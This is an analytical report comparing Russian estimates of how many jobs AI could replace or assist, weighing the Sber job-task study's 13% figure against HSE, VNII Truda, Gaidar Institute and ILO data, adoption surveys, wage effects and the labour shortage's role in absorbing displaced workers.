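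The age of the AI scores is a bigger problem. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the workers in the survey could only judge the AI they knew. By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 completed almost all of the office jobs in Signal65's test correctly. The ILO's scores for office work are therefore probably too low now, while its scores for bricklaying are still much more accurate.

Kapeliushnikov admits that further progress could make the consequences far more dramatic than his figures suggest, but he dismisses fears of very high unemployment caused by AI as "unfounded alarmism". He expects companies to adopt AI slowly enough for workers to adjust. He may be right, but his exposure scores can't establish that.

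### Who is in the 12% and who is in the 13%

The HSE preprint gives the share of each occupational group at high risk. Multiplying that share by the group's share of employment shows how much the group contributes to the 12%.

| Group | Share of all jobs, 2019 | Share of the group at high risk | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level specialists | 25.0% | 32.4% | 8.1 |
| Clerical workers | 2.9% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
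| Mid-level specialists | 13.9% | 12.6% | 1.8 |
| Service and trade workers | 15.7% | 0.1% | below 0.1 |
| All others | 42.6% | 0% | 0 |

Two-thirds of the people at high risk are top-level specialists, whose jobs normally require a degree. Business and administration specialists, a category that includes qualified accountants, make up about five of the twelve percentage points. Nine in ten IT specialists are at high risk.

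The high-risk group includes almost no shop assistants. They belong to the service and trade category, where only 0.1% of workers, about 11,000 people nationwide, are at high risk. In the job-task study, by contrast, shop assistants probably account for about 5 million of the 9.4 million replaceable workers. If that estimate is right, at most 4.4 million people can be on both lists, about half of each. They would mostly be accountants, secretaries and other office staff.

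The two groups also differ in education and pay. By Kapeliushnikov's count, 24.3% of workers with higher education are at high risk, compared with 4.2% of those who finished only secondary school. The jobs considered easiest to automate in the Sber study pay less than the average wage.

The close match at 49% is also a coincidence, because the two estimates differ on which occupations are affected. Kapeliushnikov puts 68.9% of jobs in education at no risk, while the Sberbank study counts teachers among those who will have to reorganise their work around AI. About half of machine operators and drivers face at least minimal risk in his data, but the Sberbank study predicts that AI will not affect drivers.

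### The same order of sectors

The studies agree much better about sectors. The HSE preprint has separate scores for construction and mining, which Sber's authors combine.

| Sector | HSE | Job-task study |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| IT and communications | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Science and professional services | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Construction and mining | 0.21 and 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Agriculture | 0.19 | 0.26 |

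This agreement supports the 13% estimate less than it seems to. Banks employ many desk workers and farms employ few, so any index that scores desk work above physical work will produce roughly this order, whether or not shop assistants are replaceable.

Sber's values are higher in every sector, by about 0.1 in the top three. Sber may have assumed more capable AI, which would be reasonable in November 2026. It may also have given every assisted task a fixed weight, such as a half, whereas the ILO's raters could choose any number from 0 to 100. Without Sber's formula, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do.

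### VNII Truda's earlier estimate

VNII Truda estimates that 7.5% of workers could lose their jobs or see them change seriously. It presented this estimate to Russia's upper house of parliament in mid-May 2026. Its survey covered only companies that already used AI, which made up 5–6% of all Russian companies, and gave each broad occupational group a score for "critical risk of replacement". *AI Is Preparing the Ground for Layoffs* (Vyzhutovich, 2026), a column in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, gives eight of the nine scores. The table lists them beside HSE's averages and some of the examples from the job-task study.

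| Group | VNII Truda's risk | HSE's average exposure | Examples in the job-task study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 82% | 0.53 | None reported |
| Mid-level specialists | 64% | 0.36 | Executive assistants: replaceable |
| Top-level specialists | 60% | 0.39 | Engineers, teachers, doctors: assisted |
| Managers | 58% | 0.38 | Managers: assisted |
| Machine operators and drivers | 57% | 0.22 | Drivers: outside AI's reach |
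| Skilled manual workers | 48% | 0.16 | None reported |
| Service and trade workers | 46% | 0.28 | Shop assistants: replaceable; guards: outside AI's reach |
| Unskilled workers | 37% | 0.16 | Labourers: outside AI's reach |

These percentages cannot be the chance that an average Russian in each group will lose their job. Their average, weighted by 2025 employment, is about 56%, more than seven times the institute's total of 7.5%. The institute must have scaled them down, but it has not published the formula.

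The institute may have multiplied the scores by the share of people who work in companies that use AI. To reach 7.5%, that share would have to be about 13%, which is plausible if these companies are larger than average. The regional results range only from 7% in Chechnya to 8.06% in Amur Oblast, with Moscow at 7.87%, even though companies in Moscow surely use far more AI than those in Chechnya. One would expect such a narrow range if the institute applied a single national rate of AI use to each region's mix of jobs. In that case, the 7.5% is low mainly because few companies use AI yet, and the estimate would rise as more of them adopted it.

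The institute refused to say how many people the 7.5% represents because it did not want to spread panic, according to Vyzhutovich. For the 73.6 million workers in the job-task study, 7.5% would be about 5.5 million people.

The figure originally covered people whose jobs might disappear or change, but within three weeks officials were applying it to job functions. According to Kazakov's *Kotyakov Said That AI Can Perform 8% of Job Functions* (2026), Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov said on 5 June that AI could fully replace about 8% of job functions in the medium term, and that this did not mean employers would dismiss 7.5% or 8% of their staff. The same day, RT's *Kotyakov: AI Can Perform About 7.5% of Job Functions* (2026) said AI could already do this.

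### Why the institute put its name to 13%

Neither VNII Truda nor Sber has explained how the institute went from 7.5% to 13%, but a likely explanation is a preliminary calculation by the Labour Ministry and Sber, which Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova presented at the St Petersburg economic forum in early June. Vorobyova (2026) reported in *Russia Assesses the Effect of New Technologies on the Need for Workers* that employers would need 10% fewer workers if the economy realised 30% of AI's potential. The calculation drew on foreign research and data for 900 occupational groups. The data may well have been American, since the US database O*NET covers about that many occupations.

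Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin gave a range of 10–22% at the same forum, Pravda Severa reported. If the effect grows in proportion to adoption, full adoption would reduce the need for workers by a third, and his upper figure is about two-thirds of that.

By June, the ministry was already working with the bank on what AI could do across the whole economy, while the survey by its institute, VNII Truda, covered companies that had begun to use AI. The institute probably joined the November study as part of this partnership, which meant working on a question its survey had not covered.

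The new question does not explain the new ranking, however. In the institute's survey, machine operators and drivers face a higher risk than service and trade workers. In the study it co-signed six months later, AI can replace shop assistants but not drivers. The service group also includes cooks and guards, who may lower its average risk, but nothing similar explains the different results for drivers.

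### Wages at the Gaidar Institute

An April 2026 Gaidar Institute study by Andrey Zubarev, Olga Bekirova and Deni Sugaipov used a household survey covering 2011–2024 to test whether automation or AI had affected wages, according to the institute's *The impact of artificial intelligence and automation*. The study is also the source of the list of about 50 occupations under pressure from both technologies.

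They found no effect of AI on wages, but wages grew more slowly or fell in occupations with a high potential for older forms of automation. That effect was statistically significant outside Moscow and St Petersburg.

The institute concludes that AI has not yet displaced workers on a large scale. That is probably true up to 2024, but the result is weak evidence for it because the study had few observations and its data end when Russian companies had barely started using generative AI. The finding about older automation may matter more for the job-task study, because workers can keep their jobs and still earn less because of automation, and a count of replaceable people leaves that out.

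The 50 occupations can't be compared with Sber's 39 replaceable ones because the institute's summary doesn't give the number of people working in the 50. But the published examples hardly overlap.

### Russia and other countries

The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* estimates that a quarter of jobs worldwide are exposed to generative AI, including 34% in rich countries and 11% in low-income countries. Kapeliushnikov's comparable figure for Russia, based on the same ILO index, is 31.3%. This is close to the rich-country share, as one might expect given that the World Bank moved Russia into its high-income group in 2024. The gap is wider in the index's top two exposure bands, which contain 17% of jobs in rich countries and 12.0% in Russia.

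Only the top band is odd. It contains 3.3% of jobs worldwide, according to the ILO figures in Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*, but only 0.8% in Russia, even though Russian jobs are more exposed overall than the world average. Clerical workers are by far the most common in this band, and Russia has few of them, though job titles may partly explain why so few are counted. If Russian employers call a person who enters invoices an accountant, the survey may count that person as a specialist, which would make the job's exposure score too low. This alone could make the 0.8% figure too low.

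Small differences between countries mean little because estimates vary between sources. Another ILO release, republished by the trade-development website eTrade for all, gives 41% for high-income countries instead of 34%. A joint study by the ILO and the World Bank puts the share at about 30–32%, according to the trade magazine People Matters. Russia's 31.3% is well below the 41% figure but in line with the joint study's estimate.

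The Polish scores may also fit Russian jobs imperfectly. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks than workers elsewhere, even in occupations with high exposure scores on the index. An analyst in a small Russian town may spend more time collecting paper forms than a Polish analyst. Russia is much closer to Poland than to the poorest countries, so the error is probably modest.

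Sber's total of 51% falls between two estimates from the International Monetary Fund, which defines exposure more broadly than the ILO does. According to Kapeliushnikov, the Fund's economists estimated that 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% of those in advanced economies, were in occupations highly exposed to AI. They divided the 60% into 27% whose work AI would mostly complement and 33% whose work it would complement much less, making them more likely to lose their jobs. The Sber study divides its 51% into 38% whom AI would help and 13% whom it could replace, so it is more optimistic than the Fund about how many exposed workers would benefit.

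### Definitions and real disagreements

The table brings together the Russian estimates and the ILO's figure for rich countries.

| Estimate | Question | Data | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-task study, November 2026 | Whose work could AI take over or assist? | 19 million job advertisements | Unpublished | 13% replaceable, 38% assisted |
| HSE, May 2026 | How much of each job could AI do? | ILO task scores and a 2019 labour force survey | Top band; top two; top four | 0.8%; 12.0%; 31.3% |
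| VNII Truda, May 2026 | Who could lose a job or see it change seriously? | Survey of companies using AI | Unpublished | 7.5% |
| Labour Ministry and Sber, June 2026 | How many fewer workers would employers need? | Foreign research and 900 occupational groups | 30% of the potential realised | 10% |
| Gaidar Institute, April 2026 | Which occupations face both automation and AI, and has their pay suffered? | Household survey, 2011–2024 | Not in its summary | About 50 occupations; no effect of AI on pay |
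| ILO, 2025 | How much of each job could generative AI do? | Task scores and national labour surveys | Top four bands | 34% in rich countries |

Most of the spread comes from differences in definitions. Kapeliushnikov gets 0.8%, 12.0% and 31.3% from the same scores by changing only the threshold. An analyst can also be at high risk in his data and "assisted" in Sber's without contradiction. If AI writes nearly all of a report and the analyst decides what to recommend, the ILO's raters would give the task a high score, while the Sber study would class it as a decision that a person makes with AI.

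The estimates for shop assistants conflict. Kapeliushnikov's figures put most of them in the low band, and AI could not completely take over a job if it could do little of the work. The ILO's raters considered only generative AI, so they may have ignored self-service tills, which the Sber study perhaps included. But those tills don't depend on AI, so HSE's estimate is more convincing here.

The studies also disagree about office work. Even without 5 million shop assistants, Sber's replaceable group would be about 6% of all workers, while Kapeliushnikov finds that at most 1% are in jobs that AI could do entirely. The ILO's explanation for such low figures, reported by eTrade for all, is that nearly every occupation includes some tasks that need a person.

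That supports Kapeliushnikov's lower figure, but his scores reflect the AI of 2024 and early 2025. For the end of 2026, the share of Russians whose office jobs AI could do almost entirely is probably between 1% and 6%, and it is rising.

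## What AI has changed in Russian workplaces so far

By late 2026, most Russian office workers used AI, but there was little sign that it had cut jobs or wages. This neither contradicts nor confirms the job-task study, which describes what AI could do. Most Russian employers had barely started adopting AI, and the economy was slowing, so it is hard to tell why any particular company was hiring fewer people.

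### How many employers use AI

As of May 2026, 5–6% of organisations were introducing AI, according to VNII Truda. Most of them were in wholesale trade, education and IT, according to www1.ru. Retail was not among these sectors, although shop assistants probably make up more than half of the workers counted as replaceable in the job-task study.

Official statistics give a similar number. HSE researchers calculated from a Rosstat survey that 4.8% of organisations, excluding small businesses, used AI in 2024. Rosstat's broad definition covers image recognition, speech, text, decision support and tools that make AI more efficient. Image recognition was the most common kind. Only 36% of the organisations with AI used it to process text, or about 1.7% of all those surveyed. Accountants and secretaries work mostly with text and numbers, so the 4.8% probably overstates how far AI had spread in their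 jobs.

The Bank of Russia, the central bank, surveyed companies about AI for the first time in 2026. Of the 14,700 companies surveyed, all outside the financial sector, 14.3% used generative AI and one in five planned to, according to Business Magazine's *One in Seven Russian Companies Adopts Generative AI, Study Finds* (2026). Service companies led in AI use, according to the Bank of Russia's *Monitoring businesses* (2026).

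Surveys of large companies find far higher rates of AI use. The 71% that Sber's Anna Loevskaya quoted matches a study by Yandex and the consultancy Yakov and Partners, which AKM described in *The share of large Russian companies using generative AI has exceeded 70%* (2026). The IT company Jet Infosystems put the share using language models at 86% but saw no boom in AI agents yet, according to CNews' *Jet Infosystems Study: 86% of Large Russian Companies Already Use Large Language Models* (2026).

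| Survey | Who was counted | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosstat and HSE, data for 2024 | Organisations except small businesses | Any of five kinds of AI | 4.8% |
| VNII Truda, May 2026 | Organisations | Introducing AI | 5–6% |
| Bank of Russia, June 2026 | Companies outside finance | Generative AI | 14.3% |
| Yakov and Partners with Yandex, January 2026 | Large companies | Generative AI in at least one function | 71% |
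| Jet Infosystems, August 2026 | Large companies | Language models | 86% |
| SuperJob, November 2026 | Office workers | AI tools in everyday work | 64% |

Company size explains much of the spread. In the Rosstat data, 14.9% of organisations with more than 500 staff used AI, compared with 4.1% of those with 100 or fewer. CNews reported that HSE's newer analysis, based on surveys from 2025 and 2026, also found that large businesses used AI the most. Yet Business Magazine lists small businesses among the most active users in the central bank's survey. These findings can both be true because Rosstat left out small businesses. The small organisations in its data are presumably public bodies, such as schools, and subsidiaries of larger groups. A café owner who writes advertisements with a chatbot would count in the central bank's survey but not in Rosstat's.

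The surveys of large companies also have weaknesses. Yakov and Partners questioned 150 technical directors, so even with a random sample, the 71% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. Technical directors may also count small trials that other departments have never heard of. Yandex sells AI, and Jet Infosystems sells IT services to the kind of company it surveyed.

A share of organisations can also be very different from a share of workers. In a group of 100 organisations, 90 might have 50 employees each and ten might have 2,000 each. If four of the small ones and two of the large ones use AI, those six make up 6% of the organisations but employ 17% of the staff. Only a few people in each of the six may use it.

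Some staff, by contrast, use AI without their employer's knowledge. That is probably the main reason 64% of Russian office workers can use AI while about 14% of companies say they use it. Many of these workers pay for their own subscriptions.

Russian companies and state bodies spent 95% more on introducing and using AI in 2025 than the year before, according to figures from the audit firm FinExpertiza reported by CNews. But in a survey reported by Petrova (2026) in *TAdviser and SberPro*, 65% of organisations had already had unsuccessful pilot projects with generative AI, and 80% planned to use more of it anyway. SberPro is Sber's own publication for businesses, and Sber has no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

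### What companies say about the effects

The central bank's survey of Russian employers comes closest to measuring directly whether AI has cut jobs. According to Business Magazine, the survey found that AI had not affected employment levels, although employees who used it actively had become more productive. Two-thirds of companies reported good results, but only one in ten reported higher profitability, and most were still testing the technology.

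This is decent evidence against large job losses by mid-2026, but the magazine's account is short, and the bank's announcement doesn't mention employment. The survey also left out financial companies, the sector with the highest exposure score in the job-task study. And total employment can stay the same while some companies cut jobs and others hire. HSE's Larisa Smirnykh found such a mix of cuts and hiring among Russian companies of different sizes.

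The companies in the survey also used AI for work that has little to do with the 13%. Half of them used it in marketing, and marketing and sales came first in the Rosstat data too, at 52% of the organisations with AI. A shop that uses a language model to write advertisements still needs cashiers. If companies had mainly automated invoices and payments and still employed as many people, that would be much stronger evidence against the job-task study.

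### Hiring

Sber reported in August that demand for generative-AI skills had risen fivefold in two years. The rise extended beyond technical jobs to marketing, design, social media and administration, according to CNews.

The fivefold growth started from a very small base. A later Sber count, for September 2026, found only 4,700 vacancies that listed these skills. VNII Truda's database collected roughly a million new advertisements a month in 2020–2021, and if the flow is still about that size, 4,700 is around 0.5% of it. Many employers may also expect these skills without listing them, just as few advertisements for office jobs still mention email.

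Vacancies that ask for AI skills are for people who will work with AI, so they fit the study's assisted group better than its replaceable one. Sergey Roshchin, a vice-rector of HSE, expects people who can't use AI to lose out to people who can, rather than to AI itself, according to www1.ru. The growth in these vacancies is consistent with his view, but it doesn't show whether employers now need fewer marketing staff.

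HSE's vacancy study found more employees at firms with more tasks suited to AI. Skorobogatov and Sviridov tried to separate two effects, using a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. In the model, AI takes over some of a firm's tasks but also makes the firm more productive, so it may need more people for everything else. Total employment rises if the second effect is larger. But their data end before ChatGPT, when the AI in use mostly predicted and classified things and could not have drafted an accountant's letter to the tax office. The study is therefore good evidence that employment can grow alongside AI, but its data are too old to show much about how language models are affecting Russian jobs in 2026.

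Sber found that vacancies with a high level of automation make up a shrinking share of the total. This is consistent with the job-task study, but it combines many occupations. A useful test of the 13% estimate would track advertisements for accountants, shop assistants and call-centre operators separately, and compare them with advertisements for jobs that AI barely affects.

Beginners should be counted separately, because a company that gives routine work to AI can stop hiring juniors long before it dismisses anyone. Unemployment among Russians aged 20 to 24 fell from 12.6% to 7.5% over ten years, according to CNews' summary of the same Sber research. That fall is weak evidence of how AI has affected them, because most of the decade came before generative AI and employers were short of workers of every age. The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether graduates found the kind of work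 they wanted, since one who hoped to be a bookkeeper but became a courier counts as employed.

### Time saved and pay

The job site SuperJob surveyed 1,600 employed people in 364 towns and villages across Russia between 19 October and 6 November 2026, Kommersant reported. It asked whether they used AI at work, whether they had trained for it, how far they trusted it, and how it had affected their time, workload and pay. The table gives the answers of respondents who used AI at work.

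| | Better for the worker | No change | Worse for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on standard tasks | 64% | About 20% | Some, share not reported |
| Total amount of work | 29% | 43% | About 10% |
| Pay | 5% | 77% | 5% |

At least 35% of AI users finish standard tasks faster but don't have less work overall. Some of them must be doing more work in the same hours. One user complained that their employer had shortened deadlines and added tasks, and others said they lost time checking everything the AI produced.

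If 64% of office workers use AI and 29% of those have less work, about 19% of office workers have seen their workload shrink. Only about 3% have lost pay, and roughly as many have gained. This pattern is what one would expect if companies use the saved time to produce more before they cut wage bills, and it is a reason for caution about the job-task study's figure of 25 trillion rubles.

The 5% figures rest on very few people. Even if all 1,600 respondents worked in offices, only about 1,000 used AI, so at most about 50 reported higher pay and another 50 lower pay. Some of the losses come from subscriptions that workers buy themselves. Others seem to come from managers who think a project is worth less money because it now takes less time, which could matter a great deal for people paid by the project.

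The 77% presumably meant that AI had not changed their pay, not that their pay had stayed the same, since Russian wages have been rising for years. AI's effect on pay is hard to judge, because a worker who got a 10% raise does not know how large it would have been without AI. Better-paid people use AI more, with 70% of those earning above 150,000 rubles a month using it, compared with at most 53% of those earning below 100,000. But this probably reflects their jobs and education rather than a reward for using AI.

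SuperJob surveyed people who had jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. This omission matters for the 13% estimate, which is about workers AI could replace. A job site also probably reaches people who are more comfortable online than the average bookkeeper, so the 64% may be too high.

Employers have invested little in their staff's skills. About half of the users had taken some training in the past two years, mostly free or at their own expense, and only 4% said their employer had paid for all of it. A company that seriously planned to rebuild its office work around AI would probably arrange training for its clerks. Users rated their trust in AI at an average of 3.3 out of 5.

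### Sber's own staff

Sber's own staffing is worth watching because the company has more reason and means to replace office workers with AI than almost any other Russian employer. Gref told a start-up conference on 29 September 2026 that he spends a lot of time looking for new businesses to occupy people freed up in banking, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. He put the number of people in Sberbank's network at about 200,000, according to Vesti.

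Gref, who is in a position to know, was admitting that the bank needs fewer people for its traditional work. But neither report gives a figure, and he was talking about digital technology in general. Mobile apps have been drawing customers away from bank branches for more than a decade, and cashiers who lose their jobs when those branches close are not being replaced by language models.

Measuring AI's effect on jobs at Sberbank would require the number of people in each kind of job, such as loan officers and call-centre operators, over several years. Total headcount would not be enough. If a tenth of the staff left each year, a hypothetical rate, the bank could cut 13% of 200,000 jobs, or 26,000, in about 16 months by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. If it instead moved the affected staff into new businesses, its total headcount would not fall at all.

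Gref also speaks more cautiously about AI than his bank does in its marketing. He said on 23 September that AI agents had become more accurate over the past year but that it was too early to trust them with complex tasks, Prime reported. He doesn't expect AI to replace company heads, including himself, in the next ten years.

### Weak demand and expensive credit

A Russian company that cut office staff in 2026 may have done so for reasons other than AI. The Bank of Russia judged that the economy had stopped overheating in the first quarter, according to Interfax's *Russian economy no longer overheating, but no reason to talk about overcooling* (2026). The bank's business climate index then fell from 0.9 points in June to −3.6 in July, as companies rated their current situation worse. In another of the bank's surveys that month, 44% of companies expected lower profits than in 2025 and about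 25% expected higher ones. The companies still had no plans for significant staff cuts, according to Interfax's *Decline in profit in 2026 expected by 44% of enterprises* (2026).

Gref said on 4 December that the economy was cooling and that AI was the main tool for raising productivity, according to Kommersant. A chief executive who dismisses people in such a year can attribute the cuts to either AI or the slowdown. Investors may prefer to hear about efficiency gains from AI rather than falling sales.

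The best way to separate the causes is to compare jobs within the same company or industry. If a retail chain advertises 20% fewer accounting jobs than a year earlier and 15% fewer jobs for drivers, weak sales could have reduced the need for both, while AI would mainly affect the accountants. AI could therefore explain about five percentage points of the fall in accounting jobs, but probably not all 20. A company in trouble may cut its head office before it cuts deliveries, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is much better than looking at accountants alone.

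High interest rates also make AI more expensive to introduce. The Bank of Russia's key rate was 14.25% after a cut on 19 June. A company that borrowed 10 million rubles for an AI project at that rate would pay about 1.4 million a year in interest, as much as 1.7 clerks earn in a year at 69,000 rubles a month. Most borrowers pay more than the key rate. The bank found that companies' investment activity fell in the first quarter of 2026. Expensive credit can push a company to dismiss clerks and to put off buying the system that would replace them, so that job losses come before any automation.

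### Possible and actual use in the United States

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has measured how far AI use lags behind what AI could do. It combined estimates of AI's capabilities in about 800 American occupations with data on how people use Claude at work, and called the result "observed exposure". According to Nasha Niva's *Which professions will artificial intelligence quickly replace by 90%*, AI could in theory speed up 90–96% of tasks in computing, business, finance and administration. In computing, measured use covered only 33% of tasks.

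That is a little over a third of what was possible, in a field where people took up AI early and can use the best models. Russian accountants are surely further behind. The measure counts only Claude, so it understates total AI use in American offices, and the study came out in March 2026, which is a long time ago for this technology. Sber could produce a similar measure for Russia from data on how people use GigaChat, which would be more informative than another survey of technical directors.

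About 30% of American jobs had no measured AI use, while the job-task study estimates that 49% of Russian workers are outside AI's reach. Russia has more manual workers, which explains some of the difference, but people also seem to find uses for AI in jobs that look mainly physical on paper.

Anthropic's researchers found no general rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they found that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into these occupations had fallen by 14% since ChatGPT came out. Nasha Niva takes this as a sign that companies give AI the simple tasks that beginners used to do. This is plausible, but American interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

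The researchers also compared their measure with official American employment forecasts for 2024–2034. For every ten percentage points of extra AI use in an occupation, forecast job growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. At 33% AI use, growth would be about two points lower over the decade. The forecasts may well understate AI's effect, given how fast it has improved, but they imply that a field where AI does a third of the tasks would lose far less than a third of its jobs.

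If Russia follows the same path, employers should advertise fewer jobs for junior bookkeepers and call-centre staff well before unemployment rises. Several more years of wide use without any such decline would cast serious doubt on the job-task study. As of December 2026, most Russian companies don't use language models and many of the others are still testing them, so the lack of visible job losses is to be expected whether the 13% estimate is right or wrong.

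## Whether replaced workers would find other jobs

Sber's economists expect most workers replaced by AI to find other jobs, because Russian employers are short of staff. That should keep unemployment low unless companies adopt AI very quickly. The shortage is likely to help the replaced workers themselves less, since many of the vacant jobs are physically hard, pay less or need years of training.

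### Sber's case for a gentle adjustment

Alexander Isakov, whose research centre co-wrote the job-task study, told Vedomosti in June 2026 that some industries might need fewer people with particular skills, but that Russia would not see a large and lasting rise in unemployment. Prime reported his argument that automation creates extra profit, which gives the government room to stimulate the economy, and that Russia has learned to provide such stimulus quickly. He also said the key to higher real wages was for workers to move into new, growing sectors.

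Two days before the study came out, Sber's finance director, Taras Skvortsov, said that strong demand for workers lets Russia adapt to new technology more gently than countries with high unemployment, Prime reported. In those countries, he said, technology more often pushes people out of work than into different jobs. He is right up to a point, because an employer with unfilled posts can use AI to do that work without dismissing anyone, and a dismissed bookkeeper finds a job sooner when there are plenty of vacancies.

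Isakov's point about profits holds only if replaced workers find other jobs. Suppose an employer cuts 100 rubles of wages and saves another 30 in social contributions. If all 130 become profit, the 25% profit tax brings in 32.5 rubles. But the state loses the 30 in contributions and 13 in income tax, so it ends up about 10 rubles worse off. It comes out ahead only if the worker earns a wage elsewhere, so it would have extra money to help the unemployed mainly when few people needed that help.

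### How severe the shortage is

Elvira Nabiullina, who heads the Bank of Russia, said on 9 November 2026 that the labor shortage had eased somewhat but that nothing suggested it would disappear, RIA Novosti reported. Three days later, she said it was still holding back growth, according to Prime. ABN 24's *The Economy Has Hit a Limit* (2026) reports that some enterprises were cutting staff but many companies still lacked people. Unemployment was 2.2% in both August and September, according to Prime's *Unemployment in Russia Stayed at 2.2% in September* (2026). The record low, from August 2025, is 2.1%.

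The unemployment rate is a poor guide to how much the job market has cooled. Most participants in the central bank's October 2025 rate meeting agreed that it no longer fully reflected conditions, according to Strategy Partners' *Staff Shortage*, a review with data up to December 2025. By then, fewer companies were reporting shortages, and there were fewer vacancies and more CVs. Some employers had moved staff to a shorter week or trimmed bonuses because they feared they could not rehire people later, and those workers still count as employed.

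The job site HeadHunter publishes an index of active CVs per active vacancy. It treats a value below 4 as a shortage of staff and one above 12 as a surplus. The index rose from 7.3 in October 2025 to 8.1 in November, so by HeadHunter's scale the market as a whole was no longer short of staff a year before the job-task study appeared. The site probably attracts more office workers than builders, though, so the index may understate the shortage.

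Figures for registered unemployment are mixed. The Moscow Times' *The Number of Unemployed Has Grown in More Than 50 Russian Regions* (2026) cites Labour Ministry data showing a rise in 55 regions since January. Despite its title, 161.ru's *Wild Unemployment Has Grown in the Cities* (2026) gives a national total of 276,200 for September, 1.9% lower than a year earlier. Only about one in six unemployed Russians registers, so neither figure is strong evidence. Experts who spoke to Vedomosti saw growing imbalances between regions and kinds of work, which fits the other data better than a general rise or fall.

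One of the longer-lasting causes of the shortage is the small generation born in the 1990s, which has reached its late twenties and thirties. Strategy Partners expected 0.5 to 1.2 million people to retire in 2026. The Labour Ministry forecasts that the working-age population will shrink by 6 million by 2030. That may be too high, because a chart of Rosstat data in the same review covers a range of only 3 million people over those years. Labour Minister Anton Kotyakov said in July 2026 that the economy needed to bring in about 3 million workers and specialists.

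The war and migration policy explain much of the rest of the labour shortage. About 700,000 people moved to defence plants in the first half of 2024, which brought employment there to 3.8 million. The Labour Ministry also proposed lowering the permitted share of foreigners in construction firms from 80% to 50% in 2026. Strategy Partners estimates that a peace settlement could return about 1 million people to the labour market. Defence plants would release more. Many of these people would compete with replaced workers for jobs in construction and transport. If AI takes until 2035 to replace large numbers of people, Sber's argument depends on how short of staff employers will be then.

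### How fast people would have to move

The 9.4 million people in replaceable occupations are about three times as many as Kotyakov wants to bring in. Far fewer would have to change jobs if companies carried out only the share of possible automation that Sber assumes in the baseline scenario of its office-work study. AI would then take over the equivalent of 2.4 million jobs by 2035.

Retirement would account for some of the job cuts. If 13% of the people who retire each year come from replaceable occupations, employers could close 60,000 to 150,000 posts a year without dismissing anyone, or 0.6 to 1.4 million over nine years.

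The next table shows how far unemployment would rise if every lost job meant a dismissal rather than a retirement. It multiplies the number of jobs lost each year by the time people need to find another. Prime reported that the average search in September 2026 lasted 5.7 months for unemployed women and 4.7 for men. The table uses 5.7 months and, as a hypothetical worse case, a full year.

| Jobs lost | Jobs lost per year | Rise in unemployment, 5.7-month search | Rise in unemployment, 12-month search |
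|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million by 2035 | 270,000 | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 9.4 million by 2035 | 1.0 million | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 9.4 million in three years | 3.1 million | 2.0 points | 4.2 points |

Even in the fastest case, unemployment would rise only to about 4%, roughly the rate at the end of 2022, if replaced workers found jobs within the shorter search time. Isakov's forecast is therefore plausible for any slower change. But 3 million people a year would take longer to find work than today's unemployed do, because many would have the same skills and apply for the same vacancies.

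Low unemployment can also hide losses. A bookkeeper past retirement age who loses her job may stop looking for work, in which case she doesn't count as unemployed. According to Strategy Partners, Russians who had reached retirement age already worked for an average of 2.2 more years in 2025, down from 5.8 in 2020. A clerk who takes a lower-paid warehouse job doesn't count as unemployed either.

### From the shop or the accounts office to a vacant job

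Sber's argument is strongest for shop assistants, who are probably the largest replaceable occupation and among the hardest workers to recruit. HeadHunter's index, on which a lower number means a more severe shortage, was 2.7 for retail in November 2025, compared with 4.1 for medicine and pharmacy. A supermarket that can't fill ten cashier jobs can automate its tills without dismissing anyone. Shop staff also change jobs often, so a chain can shrink its workforce by not replacing those who leave.

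However, automating shop work would also remove a fallback for other workers who lose their jobs. Shops in almost every town hire people without special training, so a dismissed secretary can often get a job in one. If AI replaced secretaries and shop assistants in the same few years, both would have to look elsewhere.

Office workers already face a harder job market. In personnel management, vacancies fell by 46% in the year to November 2025 while CVs rose by 19%, so there were 2.2 times as many CVs per vacancy as a year earlier. The index for IT was 19.4, well into the range that indicates a surplus of applicants. High interest rates and the economic slowdown may explain most of this, but an accountant replaced by AI would still have to look for office work in the same market.

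The table uses HeadHunter data from the Strategy Partners review to show where employers were looking for workers in late 2025. The obstacles are this report's own assessment.

| Field | Sign of demand | Main obstacle for a replaced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 2.7 CVs per vacancy | AI may take over the same work |
| Medicine and pharmacy | 4.1 CVs per vacancy | Several years of training for most posts |
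| Transport and logistics | Vacancies up 12% | A professional licence, or heavy warehouse work |
| Construction | Vacancies up 9% | Heavy work, and a trade to learn for the better jobs |

Pay makes it harder for replaced workers to change jobs. The jobs easiest to automate pay 62,000 to 75,000 rubles a month, according to Meduza. Most jobs that pay less are physical, and employers filling better-paid jobs want people who can make decisions or who have a trade. A clerk without a new qualification would therefore find many vacancies that pay less than her old job but few that pay more.

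Learning a trade can pay off. VNII Truda found in 2021 that employers who required a certain welding certificate offered nearly twice as much as those who did not. But a clerk earning 69,000 rubles a month who trains full-time for six months gives up 414,000 rubles in wages. If the new job pays 20,000 rubles more a month (an invented figure), she needs about 21 months to earn that back, not counting course fees. Retraining is therefore a good investment for a 30-year-old but a poor one for someone two years from retirement. Training to drive lorries is riskier still for a younger person, because software may take over much of that work as well.

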